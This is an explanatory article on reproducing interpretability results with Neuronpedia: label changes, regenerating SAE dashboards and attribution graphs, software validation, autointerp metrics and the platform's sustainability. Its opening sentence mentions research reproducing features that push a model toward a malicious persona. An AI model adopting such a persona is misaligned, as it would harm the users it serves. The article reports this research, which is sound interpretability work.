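Readers can't always test the features they can browse on Neuronpedia. The researchers Arditi and Chen, for example, reproduced an OpenAI finding about features that push a model towards a malicious persona, using two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Neuronpedia's November 2025 newsletter, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, lists dashboards for seven layers of each model. It lists live tests and steering only for Llama 3.1 8B, so readers could browse the Qwen features but couldn't test them on the site.

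### The new labels of November 2025

A feature's explanation, or label, is less stable than its address. In the same newsletter, the team announced that it had relabelled many Gemma Scope features with a new explainer designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The affected layers have about 1.6 million features in total.

| Model | Features per layer | Layers with new labels |
|---|---|---|
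| Gemma 2 2B | 16k and 65k | 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16k and 131k | 24, 26, 28, 30, 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 16k and 131k | 9, 20, 31 |

Neuronpedia seems to have kept the old labels. Three feature pages from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B still have the original label from GPT-4o mini, followed by two newer ones from Gemini models. For feature 15383, the old label is "expressions of measurement or evaluation in the context of achievements or performance", while the newest is "opening quotation marks". A reader who finds one label in a paper and the other at the top of a search result could easily think they had the wrong feature.

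The newer label fits the page better, since the tokens the feature promotes most are opening quotation marks in several scripts. But the two methods also use different evidence. The old one uses only the text on which a feature activates. Lin introduced the replacement in June 2025 and explained that it also uses the promoted tokens and what comes right after the strongest activation. For one feature, the old method produced "citation numbers" and the new one "say 8", because the next token was "8" every time. He warned that the new method might miss subtle patterns in longer texts, although he hadn't yet found a case.

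Some old labels were wrong. Feature 4096 still has one on Neuronpedia that reads "nothing, as it did not activate for any content", but the same page lists its density as 0.053%, meaning it activated on about 2,500 of the 4.7 million tokens behind the dashboard. The new labels have problems too. Feature 2878 has one label about the tokens before numbers and another about the numbers themselves.

Authors can avoid most of this confusion by quoting the label with the method and model that produced it, both of which appear on the page. These details still don't fully identify how the label was made. Neuronpedia describes the old method's settings as the default prompts from the "main branch" of its code, which developers can change at any time. Regenerating a label also requires the original language model, which its owner may have withdrawn.

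### Regenerating the data

Activations are easier to regenerate than labels. The dashboards for layer 20 list the SAE's file, the point in the model where it is applied, the number format, the text dataset and the sample size (36,864 prompts of 128 tokens). A reader can use these settings in SAEDashboard to compute a new dashboard and compare it with the old one. The densities should be close, but the passages that activate a feature most strongly may differ if the reader draws other prompts from the same dataset. A different set of passages therefore doesn't necessarily mean that either dashboard is wrong.

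Not every source has this information. For example, Neuronpedia lists the weights file for an SAE that the interpretability company Goodfire trained on Llama 3.3 70B, but displays "No Configuration Found" in place of the other settings.

Reproducing an attribution graph requires the same transcoders, the networks that stand in for parts of the model and supply the graph's features. Giuseppe Birardi's preprint on "probe prompting", for example, uses attribution graphs to study how a model recalls US state capitals. The method automatically groups a graph's features by concept, and readers can run it themselves with a public demo and code repository. They can also make a graph from the same prompt on Neuronpedia and download it with its labels. But Birardi used cross-layer transcoders, and for Gemma 2 2B the site also offers another set, which would give a different graph.

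Neuronpedia gives Birardi's graphs a replacement score of about 0.54 and a completeness score of about 0.83, and now displays both scores below its graphs. The replacement score estimates how much of the influence from prompt to output passes through features rather than "error nodes", which represent what the transcoders failed to capture. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that don't come from error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that matter most. A reader who matched both scores would have repeated the calculation, but nearly half of the influence would still be unexplained.

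All of this assumes the software computes activations correctly. Lin writes that the team validated interp-engine, the open-source program that now runs the site's models, by comparing its outputs for more than 50 models with those of other interpretability programs and of Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for running models. In the process, the team found several incorrect outputs in other programs and helped fix them.

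The errors Lin reports in some programs are a good reason to repeat older results on a second program. Lin doesn't name those programs or describe what went wrong, so researchers can't tell from the announcement whether their own results are affected. Anyone can run the public comparison scripts on the model they used, but the scripts can't detect a mistake that all the programs share.

The new program, interp-engine, should also make large experiments faster to repeat. Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration with that model, interp-engine finished about seven times faster and gave the same output. The two figures probably differ because throughput counts many requests at once. Much of the gain likely comes from vLLM, the fast model-serving software that interp-engine runs on. *vLLM-Lens* reports that another vLLM-based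 tool extracted one layer's activations from a 30-billion-parameter model 8.1 times faster than Transformers and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. Those tests used a different model and task, but they make a large speed-up believable.

### Whether the interpretation is right

*New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes a small experiment from April 2025 that anyone can repeat, because the team published the notebook. A feature in one of David Chanin's SAEs seemed to respond to words beginning with z. The team tested 427 such words from an English Scrabble list through the API, and all of them activated the feature. This doesn't show that the feature is specific to z, since a feature that activated on every English word would also pass. Checking that would require testing words that begin with other letters.

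Autointerp scores are meant to measure this for thousands of features at once. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score means that an SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random parameters.

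The researchers used three random versions of the model. One was the model before any training. For the other two, they replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but one of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. They also ran a control in which every token received fresh random numbers each time it appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

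For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the explanations. They then ran a "fuzzing" test, in which the same model used the explanation to predict whether the marked tokens in a passage had activated the feature. They scored its predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The test worked better on small models, where the random versions scored lower than the trained one. The researchers trained most of the SAEs on only 100 million tokens, but they found similar results in a smaller set of experiments with a billion.

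The explanations of the random models' features may have been true. Even a random network passes on information about which token it received, so one of its features can respond reliably to a particular word. That doesn't show that the model has learned the concept. Neuronpedia's autointerp server has the same limitation, since its scoring comes from the EleutherAI project that Heap and colleagues built on. A reader could download a feature, regenerate its activations and get the same high score without learning whether the model uses the feature.

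Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models in how many tokens each feature responded to. They measured this with the entropy H = −Σ p_t log p_t, where p_t is token t's share of a feature's total activation across its strongest passages. The entropy is zero for a feature that activates on only one token and rises as the activation spreads over more. In the trained models, it increased in later layers, as you'd expect if the features there were more abstract. The random models' features mostly activated on one or a few tokens.

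Researchers could probably calculate H from Neuronpedia's exports, but it would only be a rough filter, because the cat feature probably has low entropy too and isn't an artefact. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised models, which require training another SAE. Steering is a useful further test because it shows whether a feature affects what the model writes.

### Who contributed after the release

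Lin had hoped that researchers would write the technical parts of their own projects and merge them into the public site. Three weeks after the release, Lin described getting set up to work on Neuronpedia as "in a word, crap". A volunteer helping to debug another user's problem had just struggled to work out how to start the inference server.

By June 2025, Lin had thanked three outside contributors for code. A user called zazer0 added the option to reuse models already on the computer. Anthony Duong added a way to request tokenised text and cleaned up some of the Python. The volunteer from April, shayansadeghieh, wrote tests for the inference server, some of which the team had merged while others awaited review. These were useful improvements for developers, but none was a new research method. Opening the code had also given a small team more to review, and Lin apologised for a backlog of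 pull requests (proposed code changes), which had built up because the team was busy with another release.

Popularity figures are weak evidence of how much outsiders have contributed, because a star is only a bookmark and people often create a fork without changing anything in it. In mid-April 2026, the Neuronpedia repository had 794 stars, 98 forks and 72 open issues, a count that on GitHub usually includes undecided pull requests. SourcePulse's undated page *neuronpedia* lists 1,179 stars and five pull requests in 30 days. Lin thanked the three contributors for recent work, so three is a minimum. A full count would require going through the repository's merged pull requests and excluding the team's own.

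Neuronpedia's biggest additions have come from collaborations with laboratories. One was circuit tracing, the work that delayed the reviews. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of the Anthropic Fellows programme developed the library that generates the graphs, and Decode built the Neuronpedia integration. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June. The collaboration was a success, but the division of labour was much the same as before the release, and Decode still had to do the engineering on its own side.

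*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents four separate tools that community members have built around the platform. Michael J. Kenney's Circuit-Motifs takes graphs in Neuronpedia's format and looks for recurring patterns of connections, a technique from systems biology. Melissa Wessel's NP-Feature-Compare shows two Neuronpedia features side by side. Both depend on Neuronpedia's data or file formats, but Kenney and Wessel could probably have built them even if the website's code had stayed closed. The other two, Zach Goldfine's harness for replicating papers and Davide Zani's InterpKit, run models on the user's own computer.

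Goldfine's harness may improve reproducibility more than most additions to the website would. It gives each replication attempt a standard structure that others can review. He used it on six open models for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts.

Outsiders have also found it easier to help with SAELens, Decode's smaller library. In July 2026, Neuronpedia reported a "surge of contributions" to it and thanked four people besides Chanin. Neuronpedia also asked for ready-made Jacobian lenses for models it didn't yet cover. These lenses show concepts that a model represents internally but hasn't written, and people can contribute one without learning how the website works.

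### If Decode stopped

Neuronpedia is still active, and its blog, *The Residual Stream*, published a post on 9 November 2026 about 8.6 million neurons in nine models. Nobody has yet had to keep the platform running without Decode, so its chances of surviving are a matter of judgement.

The code would be the easiest part to save. Forks on GitHub survive if the owner deletes the original, and the MIT licence lets anyone continue from them. But the main repository belongs to Lin's personal account. If he became unavailable and nobody else had the rights to merge changes, users would have to agree on a replacement fork. The repository has a contributing guide and a security policy, but ecosyste.ms lists no governance file, where a project would normally explain who takes over.

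The data is more at risk because local copies import it from Decode's store. If the store closed, they would keep what they had already downloaded and lose access to the rest. The five terabytes of data fit on one large hard drive, so a university or another nonprofit could cheaply keep a full backup if it made one before the store closed. The exports cover features, activations and explanations. Links in papers to saved steering results and graphs would probably stop working, and feature links would probably stop too unless someone kept the domain. Readers could still find a feature on another copy with the rest of its address.

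Live tests and steering would stop as soon as nobody paid for the GPUs. Maintainers would also have to fix security problems, replace outside services such as OpenAI's embeddings when they change, and add support for new models. A copy without maintainers might be good enough to check a 2025 paper about GPT-2 Small, but it would soon be of little use for current research.

An SAE can outlast the service that first hosted it, as Goodfire's did. The company trained the SAE on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B and offered it through an API, with a map of the features and a tool that chose features to steer towards a requested behaviour. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* carries a February 2026 notice that the demo and API "have been deprecated". By then, Neuronpedia had hosted the SAE for about three months, with its own dashboards and labels, and had added steering on 22 November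 2025.

The SAE remained usable because Goodfire had published its weights and Decode could pay to run them. Decode could have done this with a closed-source website. If Goodfire had released the code of its demo but kept the weights private, outsiders would have had an interface with no features to put in it. With open platform code, the next host would not have to rebuild the dashboards and steering page, but it would still need the weights and enough GPU memory to run such a large model.
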